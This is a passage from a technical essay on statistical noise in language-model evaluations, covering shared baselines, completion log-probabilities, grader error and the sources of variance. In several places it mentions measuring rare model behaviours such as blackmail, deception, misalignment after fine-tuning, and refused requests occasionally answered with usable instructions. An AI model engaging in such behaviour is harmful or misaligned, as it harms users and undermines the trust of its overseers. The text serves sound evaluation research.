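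The resulting estimate is unbiased for the questions selected. Because the selection uses noisy data, it misses some of the questions with the largest true degradation, so on average the estimate is lower than the true worst-tail degradation. Even so, it is higher than the floor-adjusted figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, which is strong evidence that subtracting the floor overcorrects. Questions land in the tail of the simulated experiments only by chance, whereas many in the real data are there because the context made the model do worse on them, and chance has inflated their changes less.

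The choice of method can change how models rank. DeepSeek's worst tail on MMLU-Pro looks worse than Gemini's in the raw data (29.9 versus 25.8 points) but better after subtraction (15.9 versus 17.6). With separate trials, both are 20.6 points, each with a 95% interval more than 12 points wide.

Averaging squared changes instead avoids the overcorrection, because subtracting the estimated noise variance from each squared change gives an unbiased estimate of the average squared effect. This average weights large changes more heavily than instability does.

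### Two changes that share a baseline

To test whether two edits affect the same prompts, an evaluator can measure how much each edit changes the rate on every prompt and then correlate the two sets of changes. If the evaluator subtracts the same measured baseline to compute both sets, they will correlate even when neither edit has any effect.

Let m₀ be a prompt's measured baseline rate, and m₁ and m₂ its measured rates under the two edits. If the edits have no effect and all three rates come from equally many samples, each has the same noise variance v. The three errors are independent, so the changes share only the error in m₀:

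Cov(m₁ − m₀, m₂ − m₀) = Var(m₀) = v,

Var(m₁ − m₀) = Var(m₂ − m₀) = 2v,

correlation = v/2v = 0.5.

If the measured baseline rate on one prompt is 10 points too low by chance, both edits seem to raise the rate on that prompt by 10 points. With n₀ baseline samples and n samples under each edit, the correlation between the two measured effects is n/(n + n₀). This holds even if the prompts have different true rates, because v then stands for the average noise variance and still cancels. Taking ten times as many baseline samples as samples under each edit would reduce the correlation to 0.09. Using a separate baseline for each edit would remove it, which is why Li and colleagues measured their baseline twice.

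The problem arises only when each unit has its own baseline. If the units are edits to one prompt, the evaluator subtracts the same baseline from every edit's score, which leaves any correlation across the edits unchanged.

Noise also makes measured changes correlate negatively with their baselines. In the running example with 20 samples per measurement, an edit that does nothing produces a correlation of about −0.52 between the baseline rates and the changes. Extreme baseline rates are partly luck, so the second measurements tend to be less extreme. The evaluator could easily conclude from this that the edit lowers high rates and raises low ones.

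Zhang and colleagues compared four types of irrelevant text: random strings, random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions with their answers. They measured how much each type changed GPT-5.4's accuracy on each question. Between pairs of types, these changes had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, and the researchers concluded that different types partly affect the same questions. The design suggests that all four types were compared with the same 20 baseline trials, but the researchers do not say so.

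If so, the split correlations for GPT-5.4 indicate how much of this overlap is spurious. They were 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and 0.44 on SimpleQA, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.61. Noise therefore makes up 16% and 39% of the variance in the changes, and about half of that noise comes from the baseline. A shared baseline would account for roughly 0.08 of the 0.37 correlation on MMLU-Pro, so most of the correlation would remain. On SimpleQA it would account for about 0.19 of the 0.24, leaving little evidence of overlap. These figures are rough because the reliabilities come from random strings only.

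The experiments without sampling noise support a real overlap, at least for one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, where the average correlation between types of text was 0.70. But even an exact baseline leaves some ambiguity, because if the model behaves unusually on a question when nothing precedes it, every type of text will seem to shift the answer in the same direction.

### Which questions change, and whether uncertainty predicts it

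Different models have separate baselines, so baseline errors cannot create a correlation between the models' changes. Zhang and colleagues found that this correlation averaged 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, with 95% intervals no wider than ±0.02. Within each model, split correlations averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on GPQA, 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Some cases are less reliable than the averages suggest. On Humanity's Last Exam, the split correlations were only 0.23 for DeepSeek and 0.26 for gpt-oss-120b. A true correlation of 0.30 between these two models would appear as about 0.12, so their results on this benchmark are much weaker evidence about shared weaknesses than the MMLU-Pro results.

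The models' most affected questions, their "tails", overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. The Jaccard index, the number of questions in both models' tails divided by the number in either, averaged 0.09 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.05 for random tails. Noise could account for part of this excess. If two models each answer a question correctly about half the time, the measured change is noisy for both, so that question is more likely than others to land in both tails by chance.

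Noise mattered much more in the study's test of whether a model's uncertainty predicts how far irrelevant text will move its accuracy. The researchers measured uncertainty as m₀(1 − m₀), which is greatest when the model gets a question right half the time, and the effect as the squared change in accuracy. Over 1,690 questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.66 when they calculated both from all the trials.

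Much of that correlation would appear even if the context did nothing. The expected squared change would then be 2p(1 − p)/20, which is proportional to the true uncertainty. It would be 0.025 for a question at p = 0.5 and 0.005 for one at p = 0.95. The two quantities also share errors because both use the baseline trials.

Calculating the uncertainty from separate trials would remove the shared errors, but the squared change would still be noisier for uncertain questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the baseline trials into three parts and the context trials into two. They calculated the uncertainty from one baseline part and used the remaining parts to make two independent estimates of the change, d₁ and d₂. They replaced the squared change with the product d₁d₂, whose expected value is the square of the true change because the two errors are independent. The correlation fell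 to 0.21.

Noise lowers that figure, because each part contains only six to ten trials. The researchers estimate that the highest correlation their data could have shown, the ceiling, is about 0.43, and the observed value is roughly half that. They also checked whether uncertain questions change more simply because their rates have more room to move. They simulated a context that shifts the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], of every question by the same amount, and the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04 in all 200 simulations. Uncertain questions seem to be more sensitive to irrelevant text, though far less so than the original 0.66 suggested. Uncertainty barely predicted whether the text would help or hurt, and noise is unlikely to be the reason, since the estimated ceiling for that comparison is 0.55.

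## Reading the probability of a completion instead of counting samples

A rate measured from n samples can take only n + 1 values. This quantisation produces ties between units, leaves some quantities undefined and hides differences between rare behaviours. An evaluator can sometimes avoid it by calculating the probability that the model writes a particular response, instead of counting how often that response appears in samples.

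### What a coarse grid hides

Suppose ten units have ten different true rates, but eight of them have no successes in their samples. Even a predictor that ranks all ten correctly reaches a rank correlation of only 0.70, because the eight tied units share one average rank. A predictor that ranked the top two correctly and shuffled the other eight would score the same.

Counts also work poorly with log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], the scale on which going from 0.1% to 1% is as large a step as going from 50% to 91%. A measured rate of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each count, but this gives every unit with no successes in ten the value log(0.5/10.5) = −3.0, whether its true rate is 0.05 (log-odds −2.9) or 0.001 (log-odds −6.9).

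Ten samples often fail to separate a behaviour with a true rate of 0.001 from one with a true rate of 0.05. The first gives no successes 99% of the time, and the second gives none 60% of the time. The measured rates are therefore tied in about 60% of experiments, even though a million responses would contain about 1,000 cases of the first behaviour and 50,000 of the second. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about far smaller probabilities. When the probability is well below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero and cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

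Low rates are common in safety work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found many prompts where the probability of a given behaviour was below 0.01 but above zero. Some were requests that the model nearly always refused but occasionally answered with usable instructions.

### From a prompt to a log-odds

The alternative starts from a fixed completion, a piece of text that would count as showing the behaviour if the model wrote it. As Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

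log P(c | x) = Σ log π(cₜ | x, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁).

1. Write one completion that expresses the behaviour and another that expresses the opposite.
2. Place the first completion after the prompt, where the model's response would begin, and run the model over the whole text. The model generates nothing, but at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. Look up the probability of each token in the completion, take the logarithms and add them.
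4. Do the same for the opposite completion.
5. Subtract the second sum from the first. The result is the log-odds of the behaviour against its opposite.

Scoring each completion takes one pass through the model, whereas generating a response takes a step for every token (*From Understanding to Generation*, 2025).

Consider a model that has to answer a loan application with one word, "Approve" or "Refuse". Suppose "Approve" is a single token with probability 0.56. "Refuse" consists of two tokens, "Ref" with probability 0.25 and then "use" with probability 0.96. The calculation is

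log P(Approve) = log 0.56 = −0.58,

log P(Refuse) = log 0.25 + log 0.96 = −1.43,

log-odds = −0.58 + 1.43 = 0.85.

Approval has a probability of 0.56 and refusal 0.24, so approval has a 70% share of the two answers' combined probability. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other responses, such as one that begins "Based on the applicant's income". The true approval rate could be anywhere from 0.56, if all of those end in refusal, to 0.76, if all end in approval. It equals the 70% share only if the other responses split in the same proportion.

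Now suppose that deleting a sentence from the application changes the two probabilities to 0.60 and 0.20. The share rises to 75% and the log-odds to 1.10. An evaluator counting responses would need about 1,250 for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size, while reading the probabilities takes two passes per version.

### Length, wording, temperature and access

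Every extra token multiplies the probability of a completion by a number below 1. Fifty tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 have a joint probability of about 0.00001, and some tokens have probabilities far below 0.8. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for inspecting responses token by token, shows a Gemini model choosing a token it had given a probability of only 12%. *When are likely answers right?* found unusually low log-probabilities for answers from one search method, especially in two model families, and attributed them to the answers' greater length.

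*CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical understanding, divides each log-probability by the number of tokens to compare texts of different lengths. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) also averages over tokens when it scores the four options of an exam question. The average no longer measures how often the model would write the text. A two-token completion with a probability of 0.5 at each step has a joint probability of 0.25, while an eight-token completion with a probability of 0.8 at each step has a joint probability of 0.17. The model would write the shorter completion more often, even though the longer one has the higher average.

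If the units are edits to one prompt, the evaluator scores the same completion every time, so dividing its log-probabilities by its length doesn't change their correlation with anything else. *From BERT to LLMs* (2025) names both length and word frequency as distorting influences. Word frequency also matters less here, because a rare word lowers the score under every edit. If the units are different behaviours, such as blackmail and whistleblowing, each has its own completion and neither influence cancels. Making the completions the same length then helps. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) did this in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, which tested whether models can recognise text from a copy with less precise weights. They summed the log-probabilities of short answers such as "16-bit" and made all the options the same length in tokens.

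Most behaviours can be worded in several ways. The evaluator should add the probabilities of the completions and then take the logarithm, because averaging the logarithms would let one improbable wording pull down the score. The completions must not overlap. The probability of "I approve" already includes the probability of every response that begins "I approve the loan", unless the evaluator also scores the marker that ends the response. If the completions meet this condition and all show the behaviour, their total probability is a lower limit on the true rate.

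The calculation has to use the same temperature as the behaviour it is meant to measure. For two single-token answers, the log-odds at temperature T are the log-odds at temperature 1 divided by T. Odds of 7 to 3 therefore become 49 to 9 at a temperature of 0.5, and the more likely answer's share rises from 70% to 84%. A longer completion needs this rescaling at every token, over the whole vocabulary. Some sampling software also discards the least likely tokens, so a completion with a small calculated probability may never appear.

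The main obstacle is often access to the probabilities. Some interfaces list only the most likely tokens at each position. If the list has 20 entries and the last has a probability of 0.0004, a missing token has at most that probability, but its log-odds remain unknown. Others report probabilities only for text the model generated, so the evaluator can read the probability of a completion's first token but not those of the rest. *CxMP* could not obtain probabilities from GPT-5, so it asked the model which of two sentences was more likely. That measures the model's judgement about the sentences, which may differ from the probability that it would write them.

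### Why the noise disappears for a one-step answer

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends using next-token probabilities for tests in which the model answers immediately. He writes the score on a question as its expected value plus a random error. If the first token is the answer and a correct answer scores 1, the expected value is the probability of the correct token. Using that probability as the score eliminates the random error.

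Miller calculates the reduction in variance for questions whose true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true rates then have a variance of 1/12, and sampling one answer per question adds an average of 1/6. Reading the probabilities removes the 1/6, which is two-thirds of the total. Sampling each question twice removes one-third of the total, four times removes half, and six times removes five-ninths, approaching two-thirds only as the number of samples grows without limit.

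Using exact probabilities instead of sample counts helps more when the true rates are close together. In the running example, a perfect predictor's correlation would rise from 0.54 with ten samples per unit to 1 with exact probabilities, if the chosen completions capture the behaviour.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove randomness. In his example, the model then always answers correctly on questions with a true rate above one half and always incorrectly on the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. For a one-step answer, temperature 0 thus rounds every rate to 0 or 1, a coarser grid than even two samples give.

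### What remains after sampled reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends on what they happened to write. Miller therefore recommends reading probabilities only for tests without such reasoning, and repeated sampling for the rest. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can still remove part of the noise by letting the model reason and then reading the answer's probability instead of sampling the answer.

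Let z be one sampled piece of reasoning and q(z) the probability that the answer after it shows the behaviour. The true rate p is the average of q(z) over all the reasoning the model might write. The variance of one sampled answer then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + average of q(1 − q).

The first part comes from sampling the reasoning, and the second from sampling an answer once the reasoning is fixed. Reading q(z) removes only the second part, so with n samples of reasoning, the variance falls from p(1 − p)/n to Var(q)/n. Replacing a random outcome with its conditional expectation in this way is called Rao–Blackwellisation.

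If q is 0.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half, then p = 0.4, p(1 − p) = 0.24 and Var(q) = 0.04. Averaging q instead of counting answers reduces the variance of the estimate from 0.24/n to 0.04/n, so ten samples of reasoning give as much precision as 60 counted answers. The gain shrinks the more the reasoning determines the answer. The true rate is 0.4 in every row of this table.

| Answer probability after the reasoning | Var(q) | Standard deviation with 10 samples | Counted answers with equal precision |
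|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 or 0.6, equally often | 0.04 | 0.063 | 60 |
| 0.1 or 0.7, equally often | 0.09 | 0.095 | 27 |
| 0.02 in 60% of samples, 0.97 in 40% | 0.217 | 0.147 | 11 |
| 0 in 60% of samples, 1 in 40% | 0.24 | 0.155 | 10 |

A pilot can show which row is closest. If the evaluator reads q after 20 samples of reasoning and nearly all the values are below 0.05 or above 0.95, counting answers would do almost as well. That outcome seems likely when the reasoning ends by stating a decision, because the answer only repeats it. The evaluator could read the probability earlier, before the decision appears, but that would measure how the model answers when its reasoning is cut short.

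Reading q can also make a poor estimate look precise, because its values aren't limited to multiples of 1/n. Suppose a behaviour follows from one line of reasoning that the model takes 1% of the time, and almost never occurs otherwise. Ten samples will miss that line 90% of the time. The average of q might then be 0.00002. This estimate has finite log-odds and doesn't tie with others, but it is 500 times too low.

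If an interface does not expose probabilities but lets the evaluator fix the reasoning, drawing several short answers after each sample of reasoning provides part of the precision gained by reading the probabilities. Suppose q, the probability of the measured answer after a given sample of reasoning, is equally often 0.2 or 0.6. Ten samples of reasoning with five answers each then give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.089, compared with 0.155 for one answer each. Answers that follow the same reasoning are not independent, so they must stay in the same half of any split used to estimate reliability.

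### Evidence from benchmark scores

The most detailed comparisons of counted and continuous scores come from research on training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. They tested whether results from small models could predict which of two collections would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model, a choice that guessing would get right half the time.

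Small models fail almost every problem in the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, so their accuracy predicted the accuracy of large models little better than guessing. When Magnusson and colleagues instead scored the small models by the probability they gave to the correct solution, about 80% of the predictions about large-model accuracy were right. The probabilities therefore contained information about success that the small models' success counts did not.

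The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, where predictions stayed close to guessing. Their accuracy exceeded 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the large models by the probability of the correct solution. The small models' probabilities therefore predicted the large models' probabilities well but were little help in predicting which large model would solve more problems, which shows that a score can be precise and repeatable without measuring the behaviour of interest.

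In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues found that the summed probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the right answer. They suggest that this total may reflect how familiar a model is with the subject. A completion about blackmail could likewise become more probable because an edit brought up the topic, even if the model is no more inclined to blackmail anyone. Comparing its probability with that of an opposite completion on the same topic guards against this. However, scores that subtract or divide by the wrong answers' probability gave no early advantage over accuracy in *DataDecide*. With larger training budgets, accuracy and these comparative scores tended to overtake the raw probabilities.

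In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the usual score on each of 30 benchmarks with bits-per-byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. They defined signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. They defined noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints of its training, also divided by the average. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios for billion-parameter models, and the percentage of pairs of training datasets for which 150-million-parameter and billion-parameter models gave the same ranking.

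| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits-per-byte | Correct order, usual score | Correct order, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (coding) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
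| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The ratio rose most on tasks where the models seldom succeeded, and much less on reading comprehension, where the usual score was already stable. A better ratio did not guarantee better decisions. On PIQA, the ratio doubled but the share of correct orderings fell slightly. When Heineman and colleagues extrapolated from small models to a model with 13 billion parameters, using bits-per-byte reduced the relative error on 73% of the benchmarks but raised it from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD.

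The mathematics results look far better here than in *DataDecide*. Heineman and colleagues appear to have ranked the large models by bits-per-byte as well. That would explain the difference, since *DataDecide* found the same improvement when it changed the metric for both the small and large models. The studies also share many models, so they don't independently confirm each other.

This evidence is indirect for a single prompt, because both studies average over whole benchmarks and their noise comes from training, whereas Bernoulli noise comes from sampling one finished model. But for a single prompt too, a probability can reveal differences between models long before those differences change any count.

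### When token probabilities and behaviour disagree

Reading a probability removes noise only from the quantity being read. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how well the most common shortcut, the probability of the first token, matches what models write. They gave six chat models multiple-choice questions, shuffled the options into ten orders, and recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token. They then had each model write a full response without random sampling and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose.

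On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two answers differed up to 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model. Some of the mismatch came from refusals, which a comparison of option letters can miss. On MMLU exam questions, the mismatch rate was 51% for the same model, 13% for the largest Llama 2 model, and 9% to 15% for three models from Mistral.

Average scores can hide these mismatches. One Mistral model scored 53.6% when graded on its text and 53.2% when graded on its first tokens, but the two methods disagreed on 10% of the questions. Similar averages don't make the methods interchangeable for computing a correlation across units, because the correlation depends on each unit's value.

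First-token probabilities can also depend on the format of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues included an example that ended "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers to changes in the prompt. The two were similarly robust only for the one model whose first-token answers matched its written ones.

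These models are old, and larger models matched their own text better, so the rates probably overstate the problem for short answers from current models. The procedure above scores complete answers, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Izawa and colleagues give the first-token mismatch as their reason for summing over the whole answer.

A more recent result shows that first tokens with very different probabilities can lead to similar outcomes. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions with tokens of different ranks. In a chat version of Gemma 4, the top-ranked token had a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth-ranked token had a probability of 0.0000003. On school mathematics problems, the model was nearly as accurate after the twentieth-ranked token as after the top-ranked one. In the base version, before chat training, accuracy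 fell from 70% to 55% between the same two ranks.

The model may also almost never write a forced completion on its own. If two completions have probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰, the log-odds are 2.3 and the first has 91% of their combined probability. This looks like a strong preference, but their total probability is so low that the model would almost always write something else. Evaluators should report that total beside the log-odds. Supplying an improbable opening and scoring only the words after it is worse, because those words can be very likely given the opening even if the opening itself almost never occurs.

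In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared forced completions with behaviour on open-ended tasks. They ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. Another model labelled each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, including when the tested model asked the user questions and whether it stated its assumptions. The researchers also asked four models a question about each aspect and calculated the log-probability of each possible answer.

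The most probable answer matched the model's most common behaviour in only 28.3% of cases. The questionnaire has three to five options per question, so random choices would match about 25% of the time. All four models matched on two aspects, the use of decorative symbols and the timing of questions to the user. None matched on nine others, including how models handled missing information and whether they used tools to run code.

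This result is only weak evidence against completion probabilities in general, because the models were asked about their behaviour instead of being given the task itself. Part of the failure may come from limits on what models can report about themselves. However, the most probable answers matched the models' own questionnaire answers only 33.7% of the time, which suggests that how the answers were read also mattered.

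### Behaviours with countless wordings

A model can carry out a behaviour such as deception in indefinitely many ways, so no list of completions covers it. The behaviour's true rate is the total probability of all the completions that show it, and a few listed wordings may account for a tiny share of that total. An evaluator can check coverage by sampling responses and counting how many of those that show the behaviour match a listed wording. If almost none do, the log-odds are at best an indirect indicator of the rate.

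Completion probabilities can still help through importance sampling, in which the evaluator draws responses from an altered model that shows the behaviour more often. The evaluator then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose half of the altered model's responses show the behaviour, and each of those is 500 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimated rate for the original model is then 0.5 × 1/500 = 0.001. Direct sampling would need thousands of responses to find a handful of such cases.

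Dorman and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to a small model trained on children's stories, and estimated how often it writes text that is very hard to read. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes related work on harmful responses to one fixed prompt. That work built the altered model by steering internal activations, and needed far fewer samples than direct counting. The method does not eliminate noise, because a few responses dominate the estimate if the weights vary widely. The estimate is also too low if the altered model never produces some of the wordings that the original would use.

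### Checking completion probabilities against sampled rates

Before relying on completion probabilities, an evaluator can test them on a subset of the units. For each unit in the subset, the evaluator calculates the log-odds ℓ of the completions, draws ordinary responses to the same prompt, and fits the regression

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + bℓ.

A logistic regression on the counts avoids the infinite log-odds that measured rates of 0 and 1 would produce. If the model answers in one step and the two completions cover every possible response, the intercept a should be close to 0 and the slope b close to 1. An intercept far from 0 means the completions are generally more or less likely than the behaviour, which does not affect the ranking of units. A slope near 0 means the log-odds carry almost no information about the behaviour.

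If the units come from several contexts, the regression should include a separate intercept for each context, so that differences between contexts are not mistaken for accuracy within them. The subset should also cover the full range of log-odds, since a relationship that holds for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 may not hold for rare behaviours.

Noise in the sampled rates weakens their correlation with the log-odds, so the evaluator should also correct for it. In the running example, with 100 responses per unit, an observed correlation of 0.63 implies a correlation of about 0.70 between the log-odds and the true rates. With 30 units, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 0.39 to 0.90. Spreading the same 3,000 responses over 100 units narrows the interval to between 0.49 and 0.87, even though each rate is less precise.

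This correlation with the true rates, v, shows whether the log-odds are worth using in place of counts. The log-odds track the true rates better than n samples do whenever v is greater than √R. In the running example, this means that

number of samples matched = 24 × v²/(1 − v²).

Log-odds with v = 0.5 are about as informative as 8 samples per unit, those with v = 0.7 as 23, and those with v = 0.9 as 102. For benchmark questions, whose true rates differ much more, a few samples would do better than log-odds with v = 0.7. Unlike sampling noise, the error in the log-odds does not shrink with further measurement. A predictor may also share this error, for example if both the predictor and the log-odds respond to the topic of a prompt, which would make their correlation too high.

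The evaluator can also combine the two measurements in a hierarchical model by shrinking each unit's rate towards the regression's prediction for that unit instead of towards the overall average. In the running example with v = 0.7 and ten samples per unit, the combined estimates correlate with the true rates at 0.76, compared with 0.54 for the samples alone and 0.70 for the log-odds alone.

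## Variation that resampling the same prompt does not show

Reading completion probabilities removes sampling noise, but the result still applies to one prompt wording and one model version. A noise floor estimated from resamples has the same limits and also depends on a single grader. A different wording, grader or model version might have produced a different rate.

A split correlation counts as signal anything that stays the same in both halves of the data, including errors:

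| Source of variation | Across a random split of each unit's responses | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and format of the prompt | The same in both halves | Signal |
| Consistent grader errors | The same in both halves | Signal |
| Random grader slips | Different in each half | Noise |
| A provider update between one unit and the next | The same in both halves | Signal |
| Rounding differences between requests | Different in each half | Noise |
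| Training seed | The same in both halves | Signal |

An error that is the same for every unit does not affect the split correlation. If a lenient grader lowers every rate by five points, the average is wrong but the differences between units are unchanged. But if it is lenient only towards some units, it creates false differences, which recur in both halves and usually raise the correlation.

### Wording and format

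Estimates of how much wording matters vary widely. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. In Messing's own test on MMLU, four wordings of the instructions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. He left out a fifth wording, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the responses broke off early. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%, so the result depends heavily on which prompts an evaluator accepts as rewordings.

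The effect of the prompt also depends on the behaviour being measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses per prompt. The choice of prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, while differences between responses to the same prompt explained 10.6%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4.2% and 33.7%. Some of the prompts added an example or a persona, so simple rewordings would probably affect originality less.

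*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions models answer consistently falls with each paraphrase added. However, this share cannot rise as versions are added, and when responses are random it would fall even if every version were identical. A fair test compares the paraphrases with an equal number of resamples of the original question.

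An evaluator can check whether differences between units persist under rewording by measuring every unit under two wordings of the surrounding context and correlating the two sets of rates. In the running example with 100 responses per unit, two measurements under the same wording correlate at 0.81. If half of the true variance were specific to one wording, measurements under different wordings would correlate at only 0.40.

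### Grader error

The true rate, as defined at the start, counts the responses in which the grader finds the behaviour. Suppose a share b of responses really show it, and the grader misses a fraction h of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest. The measured rate then converges on

p = b(1 − h) + (1 − b)f.

With b = 0.01, h = 0.10 and f = 0.02, p is 0.029, almost three times the real share. More resamples make this figure more precise but don't correct the error. The problem is worst for rare behaviours, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

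Rewording a grader's instructions can shift the rate even when the meaning stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a model labelled more responses as harmful when told that it was a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when told that it was a "senior AI safety evaluator". This happened in all four conditions tested. The results cannot show which instructions gave more accurate verdicts.

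Comparisons can hold even when the measured rates shift. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the score at which a response counts as misaligned from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the overall pattern of differences before and after fine-tuning stayed the same.

Disagreement about individual texts damages a correlation more. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts on several qualities. On average, differences between the texts explained only 34.4% of the variance in scores, though the figure for sentiment was 74%. With a single grader, any consistent quirks in how it scores particular texts would look like real differences between them. Using a different grader for each half of the responses would expose those quirks, unless both graders make the same mistakes. To find shared mistakes,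 the evaluator needs reliable labels for a sample of responses.

### Updates, rounding and training seeds

Providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, warns that a provider can also change the software around a model while its version number stays the same. If an evaluator samples the units one after another and the model changes midway, the later units will differ from the earlier ones in both halves of any random split. Sampling the units in rotation prevents this, and comparing early responses with late ones can reveal the change.

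Rounding is a smaller problem for sampled responses than for responses at temperature 0. Computers round intermediate results, and the order in which a server adds numbers can depend on which other requests it is processing, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. At temperature 0, this changes the word the model writes, and perhaps everything after it, but at temperature 1 it changes the probability of "eggs" by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Temperature 0 therefore doesn't guarantee repeatable results. Messing cites a study in which accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of up to nine points.

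The training seed matters when the claim is about a training method. It fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, and every response from the finished model reflects the same choices. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, most of the variance in one run's gains was specific to that run. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports averages over only three seeds. With three runs, the 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side, however many responses the evaluator draws from each model.

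### Separating the sources of variation

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends reliability to several sources of error at once. The evaluator varies the sources in a crossed design, for example by combining every wording with every grader, and estimates how much variance each one contributes. The evaluator can then use these estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

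*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this approach to what models write about brands. The design crossed 20 brands, eight languages, three models and 15 prompts, giving 7,200 combinations. The 12,933 responses average slightly under two per combination. A classifier labelled each response positive, neutral or negative. The score was the classifier's confidence in that label, with a minus sign for negative responses and zero for neutral ones.

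| Share of variance | All eight languages | Without English |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 26.49% | 5.07% |
| Brand | 1.46% | 2.23% |

The language effect came mostly from English. The classifier called 591 of 1,620 English responses negative, compared with 77 of 11,313 in the other seven languages. Models may be more critical in English, or the classifier may judge English differently because English was the only one of the eight languages in its documented sentiment training data. Resampling cannot distinguish these explanations, because the classifier would treat English the same way in both halves. Żatuchin did not have people check the labels and does not conclude which explanation is right.

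The shares can also be misleading. When Żatuchin removed English, the brand variance fell by 47%, but its share rose because the total variance fell by a larger percentage.

In the full data, 69.3% of the variance was residual. The statistical model estimated only the separate effect of each factor, so the residual also includes combined effects, such as a brand that models criticise in only one language. Resampling does not average these effects away, so the large residual doesn't establish that resampling is the best use of extra runs. The study also can't show whether to use extra runs on paraphrases, because its 15 prompts set different tasks.

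### Resamples, wordings or graders

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model shows a behaviour across reasonable wordings of one scenario. The wordings have the true rates of the running example, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The graders' average verdicts differ with a standard deviation of 0.05. With W wordings, R responses per wording and G graders who each judge every response, the variance of the overall average is

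0.010/W + 0.0025/G + 0.24/(W × R).

This is a simplified version of Messing's formula, without the combined effects.

| Wordings | Responses per wording | Graders | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 100 | 0.065 |
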